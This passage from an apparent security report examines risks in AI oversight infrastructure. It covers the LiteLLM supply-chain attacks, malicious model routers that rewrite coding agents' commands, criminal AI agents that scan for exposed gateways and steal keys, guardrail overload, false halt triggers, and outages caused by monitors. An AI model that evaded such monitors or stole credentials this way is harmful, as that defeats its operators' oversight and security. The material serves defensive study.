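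Anyone who installed LiteLLM from PyPI without specifying a version was at risk, including people who installed it unknowingly because another program required it. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed it before 16:00 UTC that day to check whether they were affected, a cutoff well after PyPI had blocked the releases. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives 16:00 as the time by which LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages.

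### SolarWinds

The best-known supply-chain compromise also went through monitoring software. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors an organisation's network for faults. In 2020 attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, hid a backdoor in Orion's updates. SolarWinds signed and distributed the updates, and nearly 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers then broke into only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. They stayed hidden for about nine months, until the security company FireEye investigated a theft from its own network. TeamPCP was much less patient and took every credential it could find, which probably made it easier to notice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats SolarWinds as the precedent for attacks on the software that AI agents depend on.

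### LiteLLM's second compromise

After March, LiteLLM hired outside auditors, started paying for reports of flaws and began signing its Docker images. A digital signature lets customers check that a release came from the developer and that nobody has changed it since. Customers who check it have good protection against an outsider who uploads a fake release, as TeamPCP did.

On October 21 LiteLLM published malware again. LiteLLM acknowledges that this time its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was genuine, as it had been at SolarWinds. A signature shows which process produced a release, so it doesn't protect users if attackers have compromised that process.

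*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when an employee accidentally published the master key to an experimental internal system for running coding agents. LiteLLM removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to get into the system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. Somebody had given the agents this token so they could propose code changes, but it carried full permissions.

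The attacker also used it to steal tokens from two engineers. LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that it could publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them, so the attacker could do both with the stolen tokens. Wang points out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway, though this would have left more obvious traces.

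Short-lived keys are the remedy for the first step. If the master key had expired after a day, or even a month, it would not have mattered that someone forgot about it. Short-lived keys do less against an attacker who already has access. The Commission's attackers used their key the day they got it and created another, so an expiry date would have helped only if the stolen key had also lacked permission to create new ones.

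The pinned Docker image didn't protect everyone in October, because the attacker replaced the image itself. Developers attach labels such as "latest" to their images and can move a label from one version to the next. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that "latest" and even "main-stable", the label for stable releases, pointed to infected images. Customers who had pinned an earlier version by number were safe. CERT-EU recommends pinning build tools by their hash for this reason. A hash is computed from the contents, so nobody can replace them without changing the hash.

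LiteLLM noticed the attack after about 80 minutes. PyPI froze the release soon afterwards, but the Docker images stayed up for nearly another hour while LiteLLM woke the people who could remove them. Martin reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be used with stolen Amazon logins. By October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

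In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with "keyless" signing, in which the release process gets a new short-lived certificate each time, leaving no signing key to steal. This would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker controlled the process that does the signing.

### How long to wait before updating

Pinning a software version protects a company from problems in the newest release, but it also keeps out that release's security fixes. Attackers were exploiting one LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. A company that pinned its version in March and never updated it would have been open to that attack.

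Waiting a day to install new releases would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions, since each was available for less than three hours. It would also have left up to half a day before those 36 hours ran out. This is a decent rule for a gateway, but it relies on somebody else installing the release first and noticing the problem. If everyone waited a day, the discovery might come a day later too. No delay that a company would tolerate would have helped against SolarWinds.

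Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so LiteLLM now releases fixes for its most severe flaws first to customers with access to a private registry. It publishes them once those customers have had time to upgrade, which leaves everyone else on the vulnerable version a little longer.

### Gateways with the door open

Many attackers don't need a supply-chain compromise, because the gateway's owner has left it open to the internet. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a Wiz scan of roughly 3,000 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways. Of these, 9.6 percent, or nearly 300, accepted a default master key or required no login. Wiz also found that a logged-in attacker could take full control of the machine through LiteLLM's custom guardrails, a feature that lets customers write their own oversight checks as code.

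Amazon has seen attackers automate the search for such gateways. Moses, Amazon's head of information security, reports that from October 3 to November 5, 2026, the company's decoy servers posed as AI model services and received requests from criminals' AI agents. The agents treated the decoys as the models they ran on, so they sent Amazon their working memory, including notes on what they had found.

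Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) summarises those notes. The agents looked for LiteLLM and about a dozen similar tools, took the provider keys stored inside, tested them and put the working ones in a shared pool. The models that ran the search were then paid for with the stolen keys. The agents mostly got in through ordinary carelessness, such as default passwords and management pages without a login. The records covered hundreds of targets, counting attempts rather than successful thefts. The agents also placed little value on keys that had been public for more than 30 days, which is some evidence that replacing keys regularly works.

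A login page doesn't fully solve this, because some people who are allowed to use a gateway shouldn't have its keys. Crosley describes a flaw, fixed in August, that let any LiteLLM user make the gateway send its provider keys to an address the user chose. An intern with permission to ask a model questions could have taken the keys to the whole company's account. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in mechanisms that many users share.

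The oversight functions sometimes leak credentials without any attacker. In March, LiteLLM reported a bug in which certain custom guardrails caused it to copy users' credentials into its logs, where anyone with log access could read them.

The remedy is to keep the provider keys outside the gateway, most simply in a separate vault from which the gateway fetches them when needed. This would have kept them out of LiteLLM's database, which the October malware searched for provider keys. According to the security company Penligent, the attackers who exploited the flaw in SC Media's report targeted the same stored credentials. But an intruder who controls the gateway can still request the keys from the vault.

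A stronger version never gives the gateway the keys. The gateway routes, logs and filters each request, then passes it to a small separate program that adds the key and forwards the request. An intruder in the gateway could still run up a bill by sending requests through that program, but could not take the key and use it elsewhere, so the misuse would end when the company removed the intruder. The small program also becomes a target, but because it does so little, it comes much closer than a full gateway to meeting Anderson's requirement that people can analyse a security mechanism completely. Digital Matters also recommends giving each application its own key with a spending limit, which caps the loss from any one theft.

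### Gateways run by dishonest people

Some gateways belong to the attacker from the start. A router is a gateway that sells or gives away access to many models through one address. People use routers because they are cheap, or because a provider doesn't serve their country. Normal web encryption doesn't protect the customer from the router, because the customer's encrypted connection ends there. The router reads the request and opens a new connection to the model provider. The reply also passes through the router, which can change it.

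Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers (28 paid and 400 free). They connected a coding agent to each one in a sealed test environment, ran every command the router returned and watched the results. They also planted Amazon credentials and a cryptocurrency key in the traffic, much as Dragos later did on a larger scale.

| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
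|---|---|---|
| Changed the agent's commands to run malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2 percent of the routers altered commands, and 4 percent used stolen credentials. Paid routers seem less likely to misuse credentials, but the sample included only 28 of them. Even if they misused credentials as often as free ones, there would be about a 30 percent chance of finding no case.

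The true rates could be higher, because the tests may have missed routers that alter commands only under certain conditions. Two of the nine routers that altered commands were of this kind. One altered nothing during the first 50 requests, so a customer's short trial would not have exposed it. However, Crosley, who checked the full study, notes that most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and forums, and that Liu and colleagues did not test established services such as OpenRouter. The results are also little evidence about a gateway run by a company's own IT department.

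A router run by an honest operator can also pass its traffic to one run by a dishonest operator. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays as bait, and other people's routing chains soon began using them. The relays received 440 coding sessions from strangers, containing 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was running commands without asking its user, so whoever controlled the relay could have run almost anything on that user's machine. The users had chosen only the first router in the chain and could not see the rest.

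A customer can check commands before the agent runs them. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that allowed downloads only from approved sites and installations only of approved packages. It stopped all 1,000 altered commands in their test and wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless ones. When they simulated an attacker who knew about the filter, it stopped none. They would prefer model providers to sign their responses, so that the agent could verify that a command is the one the model produced, but they found no major provider that does this. Signed responses would not prevent theft, because the router reads the customer's secrets before the request reaches the provider.

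*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a fix for both problems. In this design, the part of the router that carries the traffic runs inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. The customer's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave. The break-in at NEAR AI is a reason for some caution about protected hardware, but this design keeps the protected code small, so less can go wrong.

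It does this by having the protected code only forward traffic, unaltered. That suits a customer who only wants access to models. A company that uses its gateway for oversight could put its guardrails inside the enclave too, but each check would add to the protected code, and the company would again be relying on a large program that can read all the traffic.

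## Attacks through what the monitor reads and what it is allowed to do

Even a monitor with clean software and well-guarded keys has to process the input it receives. Much of that input comes from strangers, and there is more reason for a monitor to open it than for most programs to, because monitors are built to examine suspicious material. A monitor also often does this with more privileges than the program it protects. Makers of ordinary security software have struggled with this problem for more than 20 years.

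### The Witty worm

On March 19, 2004, a worm called Witty began to spread across the internet, copying itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. It infected only computers running security products from one company, Internet Security Systems (ISS). These products inspected incoming traffic, and their code for interpreting messages from a chat service had a flaw. Inspecting the worm's message was enough to infect the machine.

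Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, tracked the worm using a large block of unused internet addresses. Witty sent its messages to random addresses, so about one in every 256 reached this block. They estimate that it infected at most 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes. It overwrote random parts of each machine's hard disk until the machine crashed. Twelve hours after the worm started spreading, half of the infected machines had stopped transmitting.

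Whoever released the Witty worm seems to have known the addresses of many vulnerable machines. An infected machine sent about 357 messages a second on average, and only about one internet address in 360,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. A single machine searching at random would have needed about 17 minutes to find its first victim, but Witty had 110 machines within ten seconds. Shannon and Moore conclude that the attacker used a prepared list or machines compromised earlier.

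ISS had announced the flaw and released a fix only the day before. Waiting a day to install updates would have protected LiteLLM's customers from both malicious releases, but an ISS customer who waited a day could have lost a hard disk. A company therefore needs to install updates sooner when they fix code that strangers can reach. Shannon and Moore point out that the victims took security seriously enough to run a firewall, and argue that if even they could not patch in time, the internet cannot rely on users to apply patches.

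### Flaws in antivirus software

Ormandy (2016), of Google's Project Zero security research team, found several critical flaws in Symantec's antivirus engine. Symantec used the same engine throughout its range, so the flaws affected 17 Symantec products for large organisations and eight Norton products for consumers and small businesses (Fortune, 2016).

The flaws came from two things a scanner has to do: unpack compressed programs to see what they contain, and interpret complicated formats such as PowerPoint files. Ormandy considers it extremely hard to write safe code for this, and Project Zero had found similar flaws in products from Kaspersky, ESET and others. Symantec ran some of its unpacking code in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a flaw can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Because the scanner examined files as they arrived, an attacker could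 exploit a flaw by sending an email, even if the recipient never opened it.

Some of the danger came from neglect. Symantec had not updated some of the open-source code in its engine for at least seven years, and that code had dozens of publicly known flaws. Symantec fixed the problems quickly once Ormandy reported them. Ormandy found flaws rather than attacks, so his findings don't show how many customers were harmed.

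Ormandy recommends sandboxing, or running the risky code in a compartment with very few privileges, so that an attacker who takes it over gains little. An AI monitor that opens attachments can do the same. The program that extracts text from a PDF needs no network connection or keys, and it can run in a separate process from the part that approves actions.

### Products that decrypt web traffic

Browsers encrypt web traffic so that nobody between the user and the website can read it. Employers and antivirus companies often want to inspect that traffic for malware, so their products end the user's encrypted connection and open a second one to the website, as did the AI routers that Liu and colleagues tested. Kairos's proxy decrypts an agent's traffic for much the same reason. The browser accepts an inspection product's connection because someone has added the product's certificate to the computer's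 list of trusted ones. The user's security then depends on how well the product handles the second connection, which the browser cannot check.

*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured how well the products did this. A browser starts each encrypted connection by listing the methods it supports, and each browser's list is distinctive. If a connection is labeled as coming from Firefox but lists methods that Firefox has never supported, some other program must have opened it. The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections collected in 2015 and 2016 at Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites and Cloudflare, a company that then delivered about 5 percent of web traffic.

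They then graded each intercepted connection and compared it with the connection the browser would have made without interception. "Severely broken" means an attacker on the network could intercept and decrypt the traffic. The last three columns of the table are shares of the intercepted connections.

| Where | Connections intercepted | More secure | Less secure | Severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
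| Firefox updates | 4.0% | 0.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 4.1% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Shopping sites, company network devices only | Included above | 0.9% | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| Cloudflare, US traffic | 10.9% | 14.0% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

Multiplying the columns gives the share of all connections that interception weakened, roughly 2 to 5 percent at these three places. The gains at Cloudflare came mostly from outdated browsers, whose own encryption was weaker than the product's.

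Company network devices are the closest match to an AI gateway, and they have the worst results in the table. Durumeric and colleagues also tested 12 of these devices in the laboratory. With default settings, 11 weakened the connection, and five had severe flaws such as accepting invalid certificates. Different settings could make many of the devices more secure, but the settings were confusing and poorly documented.

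The Firefox row is weaker evidence about security products, because almost half of those interceptions matched software of unknown purpose on Android phones. The study also graded only the encryption and did not count the malware that the products caught, so it can't show whether customers were worse off overall. The measurements are ten years old, and both browsers and inspection products have changed since then.

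Durumeric and colleagues urge antivirus companies to reconsider whether to intercept traffic, since their software already runs on the user's computer and can read the content there. A developer can similarly place a monitor inside the agent's own program, as Datadog did with the second agent in Matsuzaki's test, instead of intercepting its encrypted traffic. But an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to interfere with the monitor.

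All of these products had coding mistakes or bad settings, which a vendor can fix, but no such fix keeps untrusted text from influencing an AI monitor. How much harm this influence causes depends on what the monitor is allowed to do.

### The Athens wiretaps

Phone companies build wiretapping functions into their networks so that police with a warrant can listen to a suspect's calls. From August 2004, somebody used the function in Vodafone Greece's network to tap about 100 phones. The targets included the prime minister, his wife and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice.

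*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical records. Vodafone's switches came from Ericsson, whose wiretapping system has two parts. Software in the switch copies a call and sends the copy to the police. A separate management program lets the phone company's staff enter each court order and keeps a record of it. Auditors can compare the active taps with the court orders, and a tap without an order is probably illegal.

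Vodafone received the copying software in a routine upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the management program. Its network could therefore tap phones, although Vodafone had no use for this and lacked the normal means of noticing a tap.

The intruders added their own software to four switches. It used the copying function directly, sent a duplicate of each call to phones the intruders controlled, and hid itself from the commands technicians use to inspect a switch. Nobody noticed until January 2005, when the intruders updated their software and accidentally blocked some text messages. Ericsson investigated the failures and found the tapped numbers in stored copies of the switch's memory.

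Buying the management program might not have been enough, because the intruders kept their list of numbers in a hidden part of the switch's memory. An audit that queried the switch for its active taps would have relied on a machine they controlled. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest auditing from a separate computer with its own software. They write that the evidence disappeared because Vodafone removed the rogue software within days of learning about it, which almost certainly warned the culprits, and because the switches kept their transaction logs for only five days. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible.

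The simplest precaution would have been to leave out the copying software. Similarly, a company that uses its gateway only to keep logs could remove the gateway's ability to rewrite responses.

### Salt Typhoon and the FBI's wiretap network

In 2024 US officials revealed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, had broken into American phone companies. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the breach affected at least nine providers, including Verizon and AT&T. A US law, CALEA, requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports that the group got into several companies' wiretap systems, which hold police requests for wiretaps.

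In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, stated that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and some information covered by court-ordered requests. They had also compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The statement doesn't say that the intruders listened to anyone through the wiretapping systems. The public evidence shows only that these intruders read records kept for the police, whereas those in Athens used the power to listen.

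Those records are valuable in themselves. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) notes that CALEA covers court orders for surveillance of foreign agents. A foreign intelligence service with access to such orders could learn which of its spies the FBI was watching.

Wiretapping systems were only partly to blame for the campaign. Fortune (2024) reported that US officials came to believe the group wanted wide access to Americans' information. Gallagher describes a 2022 report, commissioned by CISA and kept from the public for four years, that had already found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. The intruders would probably have got in somewhere even without a wiretap law.

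The FBI later found that Salt Typhoon had targeted about 80 countries, and it notified at least 600 organisations that the group had shown interest in their systems (DiMolfetta, *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says*). In February 2026, a senior FBI cyber official said the group remained a broad threat to government and business (CyberScoop, 2026).

Phone companies must still build access for wiretapping, but the rules for protecting it have become looser since the hack. In January 2025 the US telecoms regulator ruled that CALEA requires phone companies to protect this kind of data from intruders, and the privacy group EPIC (2025) supported the ruling. The regulator has since rolled back the safeguards it adopted after the hack, and in September 2026 two senators proposed voluntary standards with independent certification (DiMolfetta 2026, *Senators propose voluntary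 telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

Agencies that use wiretaps have also had trouble protecting their wiretap systems. On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the network held data from electronic surveillance and personal information about people under investigation. The FBI named no suspect when it informed Congress in early March, according to TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’*.

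### The dispute over built-in access

Computer scientists and governments have argued for decades over whether access built for the authorities can be kept from everyone else. Abelson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Keys Under Doormats* that this can't be done safely at the scale of the internet. They were responding to calls for "exceptional access", a way for police with a warrant to read encrypted messages.

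Their objections are mostly practical. Modern messaging apps discard their encryption keys after use, so someone who steals a key today can't read last year's messages. Exceptional access would require someone to keep a way to decrypt them. It would also add complicated code to systems that engineers already struggle to secure. The credentials that unlock the messages would attract the most capable attackers, because one theft would expose so many messages. And if one government can demand access, others will too, including governments that jail their critics.

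*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by many of the same experts, criticizes an alternative called client-side scanning, in which the user's own phone checks messages or photos against a list of forbidden material before encrypting them. This leaves the encryption intact, but Abelson and colleagues argue that it only moves the surveillance to an earlier point. The phone's owner can't see what is on the list, and a government could pressure the company to add political material to it. Attackers can also easily obtain and study a scanner that is on millions of phones.

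Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, made the best-known case for the other side. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), they argue that critics should judge specific designs instead of rejecting the whole idea. In their example, given a warrant, a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a conversation. This needs no master key, because the company already controls who joins. It partly answers the objection about concentrated keys, but the app would have to hide the extra participant from its users, and anyone else who gained control of that feature could hide in the same way.

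In 2022 Levy and Robinson defended client-side scanning for child abuse images, writing that they had found no reason it could not work safely in many situations. Apple's 2021 design shows what limits are possible. It would have searched only for images that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had listed, and Apple could have examined an account only after about 30 matches. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022 after heavy criticism.

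Both sides accept that built-in access helps some investigations and creates some risk. They disagree about whether rules and engineering can keep the risk small for decades, under future governments. The Athens case is good evidence that the danger is real, but we can't use it to estimate how common illegal taps are, because the most successful ones remain undiscovered.

Much of this argument also applies to AI oversight, including the objections about concentrated targets and expanding purposes. The objection about breaking encryption usually doesn't apply, because most AI providers can already read their customers' prompts in order to answer them. Apple would have needed new list entries from two organisations to search for something else. Editing one sentence might be enough to change what an AI monitor searches for if it follows a written policy, so a company should control who can edit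 that policy as strictly as it controls its keys.

### Commands that stop an AI system

An attacker who steals the power to stop an AI system can do damage, even though this power looks safer than the power to read the system's traffic because it gives the attacker no information.

OpenAI expanded its ability to monitor and halt its models during 2026. Its monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before acting, and other programs watch the model's internal state. An automated investigator examines anything suspicious and can alert staff, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In August OpenAI wrote that it expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. In November it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35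 seconds of a halt order.

If the 30-minute rule still applies, the machinery is no longer what takes the time. In the slowest case a harmful job would run for about half an hour while people decided, and for another 35 seconds while the order took effect. OpenAI could shorten the wait by letting the monitor issue the order itself, but then anyone able to provoke a false alarm could stop the work. (Overloading a guardrail with requests can stop work too, without any halt order.)

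The harm from a mistaken stop varies widely. A training run can usually resume from its last saved copy, so a false alarm wastes some computing time. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in both the old location and the new one, or in neither. For research jobs like OpenAI's, a sensible rule is to let one worried person halt a job but require a review to restart it.

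A central halt system also has to treat the monitors differently from the jobs they watch. If the same command can stop both, an intruder could switch off a monitor and leave the job running. It is safer for jobs to fail closed, so that a job stops when its monitor does.

### Kill switches in chips

A halt system inside one company stops that company's own work, but some proposals would put controls into the chips that run AI, which would affect every customer who buys the chips.

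In August 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber argues that a permanent hardware control, which the owner could not remove, is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to take over. He compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found security flaws. He contrasts such controls with features that owners choose to use, such as remotely wiping a lost phone.

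Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this. It wanted to sell chips in China, where officials had just questioned it about possible hidden controls, and no foreign customer wants a chip that the US government can switch off. The security argument is still serious. Hospitals, banks and armies rely on the same few chip designs, so one stolen key might stop many of them at once, and a flaw in the silicon may be impossible to patch.

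Supporters of hardware controls mostly propose something narrower. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) want to enforce export rules on chips that smugglers can otherwise move to any country. They argue that this needs neither secret monitoring nor a backdoor. A chip could, for example, require a licence that its maker renews periodically, and run slowly or not at all once the licence expires. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, focuses on checking where chips are.

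These designs fail in different ways. A thief who steals the signing key for a remote kill command can stop every chip that obeys it. If the key is for an expiring licence, the thief can issue licences to smugglers, which defeats the control but doesn't affect honest customers. Their chips would stop working only if something prevented renewals, and a renewal period of several months would leave time to fix that. A location check that only reports to the maker can't stop anyone's work, though it reveals where customers keep their chips. Reber's argument is therefore strong against remote kill commands and considerably weaker against the other two.

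Congress may soon have to choose between such designs. In August 2026, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after several AI companies had disclosed security incidents, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

### Separating the powers to read, stop and change

A typical gateway can read, stop and change traffic, so an attacker who breaks into it gains all three powers. Each power allows a different kind of harm, and a monitor can often work without one of them.

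| Power | What a thief could do with it | What a monitor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Copy passwords and private conversations | Judge what a request is for |
| Stop | Halt work, or lock out chosen users | Prevent a harmful action it has noticed |
| Change | Replace a safe command with a harmful one, or delete a warning | Remove a password from a prompt and let the rest through |

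A company could separate reading from acting by letting one program read the traffic without giving it keys or control over the system. That program would send a short verdict, such as a category and a severity, to a second program that can stop a job but has no access to the text. An attacker who took over the first program could still copy conversations, cause false alarms and hide real attacks, but could not rewrite an agent's commands. Taking over the second would let an attacker halt work but reveal almost nothing.

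The power to change is the most dangerous of the three and often the easiest to remove. The monitor can reject a prompt that contains a password, instead of editing the password out, and let the application that wrote the prompt fix it. This is less convenient, and users will notice the rejections.

Separation also reduces accuracy, because the stopping program doesn't receive the conversation and so can't check whether a verdict is sensible. If someone fooled the reading program, a limit on automatic stops, with a person approving any beyond it, would contain the damage. An attacker who knew about the limit might use it up before the real attack.

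Durumeric and colleagues mention two ways to limit how much an inspector reads. The first, mcTLS, lets the two ends of a connection decide which parts each inspection device may see. The second, BlindBox, searches encrypted traffic for particular patterns without decrypting it. Such a search could find a known password or a marked document, but it would do little for a monitor that has to judge intent.

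Some powers should require two people to approve their use. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this in 1975, calling it separation of privilege and comparing it to a bank safe-deposit box that needs two keys. Suppose ten employees can each order a halt, and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing their credentials to a thief. The chance that a thief can order a halt during the year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. If any two of the ten must order a halt together, the chance falls to about 0.4 percent.

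Requiring two people to authorize a stop protects less against stolen credentials if one intrusion can take both, and LiteLLM's attacker stole tokens from two engineers in a single intrusion. Storing the two credentials on separate devices helps. The requirement also delays the stop. The delay is worth accepting for a command that could switch off thousands of customers' chips, but not for stopping a research job that may be doing harm.

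The record of how overseers use these powers should also be kept separately. If the people who can read conversations or halt jobs can also edit the log of who did so, they can hide misuse, and so can an intruder with their credentials. A separate team could hold a copy that it can add to but not alter, and regularly compare it with the approved requests, as Vodafone could have compared its taps with court orders if it had kept both lists.

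## Outages caused by the oversight layer

An inline monitor can cause an outage without any attacker, because work that must pass a check stops when the check fails. A service that works 99.9 percent of the time is down about 8.8 hours a year. Suppose its owner adds an inline monitor that also works 99.9 percent of the time, and the two fail independently. If the monitor fails closed, blocking work while it is down, the service works only when both do, or about 99.8 percent of the time (0.999 × 0.999). Downtime doubles to about 17.5 hours a year. If the monitor fails open, letting work through unchecked, downtime stays at about 8.8 hours, but the service also runs unmonitored for about 8.8 hours.

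Each additional fail-closed check adds almost as much downtime as the one before it. A coding agent that depends on a gateway, two guardrails, an action check and the model is down for nearly 44 hours a year if each of the five works 99.9 percent of the time.

These figures change if the failures aren't independent. A monitor that runs in the same data centre as the service will sometimes go down with it, and those hours count only once. Two monitors that failed independently would both be down for only about 32 seconds a year. But spare monitors usually run the same software and receive the same updates, so a bad update can break them all together, as happened in several of the outages below.

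### Who is harmed when a monitor breaks

When a fail-closed monitor breaks, the company and its customers notice at once, because the customers lose the service and the company loses their business. The harm from a broken fail-open monitor falls on the people it was protecting, such as patients whose records an agent sends to the wrong address. These people may not be customers, and they may never learn that the monitor was off. A company that mostly hears complaints about downtime therefore has a reason to choose a fail-open monitor even where that does more harm overall.

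A fail-open monitor's outages matter most when an attacker can cause them. If attacks came at random times, a monitor that detects 90 percent of them and is off 0.1 percent of the time would still catch 89.9 percent. But an attacker who can break the monitor can attack while it is down, when it catches none. Breaking a fail-closed monitor only causes a stoppage, which is useful for sabotage or extortion but doesn't let a harmful action through.

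*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) showed that attackers can overload a guardrail so that the agent waiting for its verdict stalls. A time limit on each check doesn't solve this, because the developer still has to decide what happens when the time runs out. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed (block the action) when review is unavailable.

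### OpenAI's outage of December 11, 2024

In December 2024, a new monitoring tool disrupted every OpenAI service. The tool collected performance data about OpenAI's computers and did not examine what the models were doing, so it was not an AI monitor in the sense used here. But an AI monitor that runs on every machine could fail in the same way, and OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains the failure in unusual detail.

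OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, groups of computers managed by software called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the machines, and a data plane, which does the work, such as answering ChatGPT users. The data plane can mostly run without the control plane, but programs need the control plane to look up one another's network addresses.

The new tool made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. If the work per request grows in proportion to the cluster's size, the total load grows with the square of the number of machines, so a cluster ten times as large has 100 times the load. OpenAI had tried the tool on a test cluster the day before and seen nothing wrong, because the problem appeared only above a certain cluster size. Engineers had also checked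 how much memory and processing power the tool would use, but not how many requests it would send to the control plane.

OpenAI applied the change to all its clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Pacific time. As the large clusters' control planes failed, the programs on them kept running because each machine keeps copies of addresses it has recently looked up. While these copies lasted, the services looked healthy, so the rollout continued. The copies expired over about 20 minutes, and the programs then all needed fresh addresses, which added to the load on the control planes.

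OpenAI's existing monitoring worked well. It alerted engineers at 3:13, and the engineers knew the cause by 3:16, as the first customers noticed problems. They needed to remove the tool, but could only do so through the control planes, which were too overloaded to respond. So they shrank the clusters, blocked some of the requests and added capacity at the same time, until they regained access to the control planes.

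The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after the engineers found the cause, at 4:36, and the last recovered at 7:38. The disruption lasted four hours and 22 minutes, about half the downtime that 99.9 percent availability allows in a year.

### CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack and regularly downloads new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields in February 2024, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Nobody noticed for months, because the 21st field in every such rule contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value.

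On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did use the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a value beyond the end of its list and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, as Symantec's unpacking code did, so the whole computer crashed with it. Hospitals cancelled appointments, air travel was in disarray and television stations went off the air, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

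CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many computers that had received it crashed again before they could download a correction. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines were online.

Google's failure was in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's usage limits. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to code added on May 29, 2025 for a new kind of limit. The code could not handle a policy with blank fields. On June 12 such a policy entered Google's database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

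Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built an off switch for the new check, and the switch was in effect everywhere after 40 minutes. But in the largest regions, all the restarting copies of Service Control tried to read the same database at once and overloaded it. One region took about two hours and 40 minutes to recover. The outage hit other companies that rely on Google, including OpenAI, as ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports.

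Cloudflare's network passes requests between websites and their visitors, much as a gateway does for AI models. A machine-learning model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a list of traits that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that on November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions filled this list with duplicates. The list normally had about 60 entries, but the duplicates pushed it past the 200 that the program reading it could take, and the program crashed.

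Cloudflare was moving customers from an older version of its traffic software to a newer one, and the failure affected the two versions differently. On the newer version, visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks a likely bot. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away real people, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

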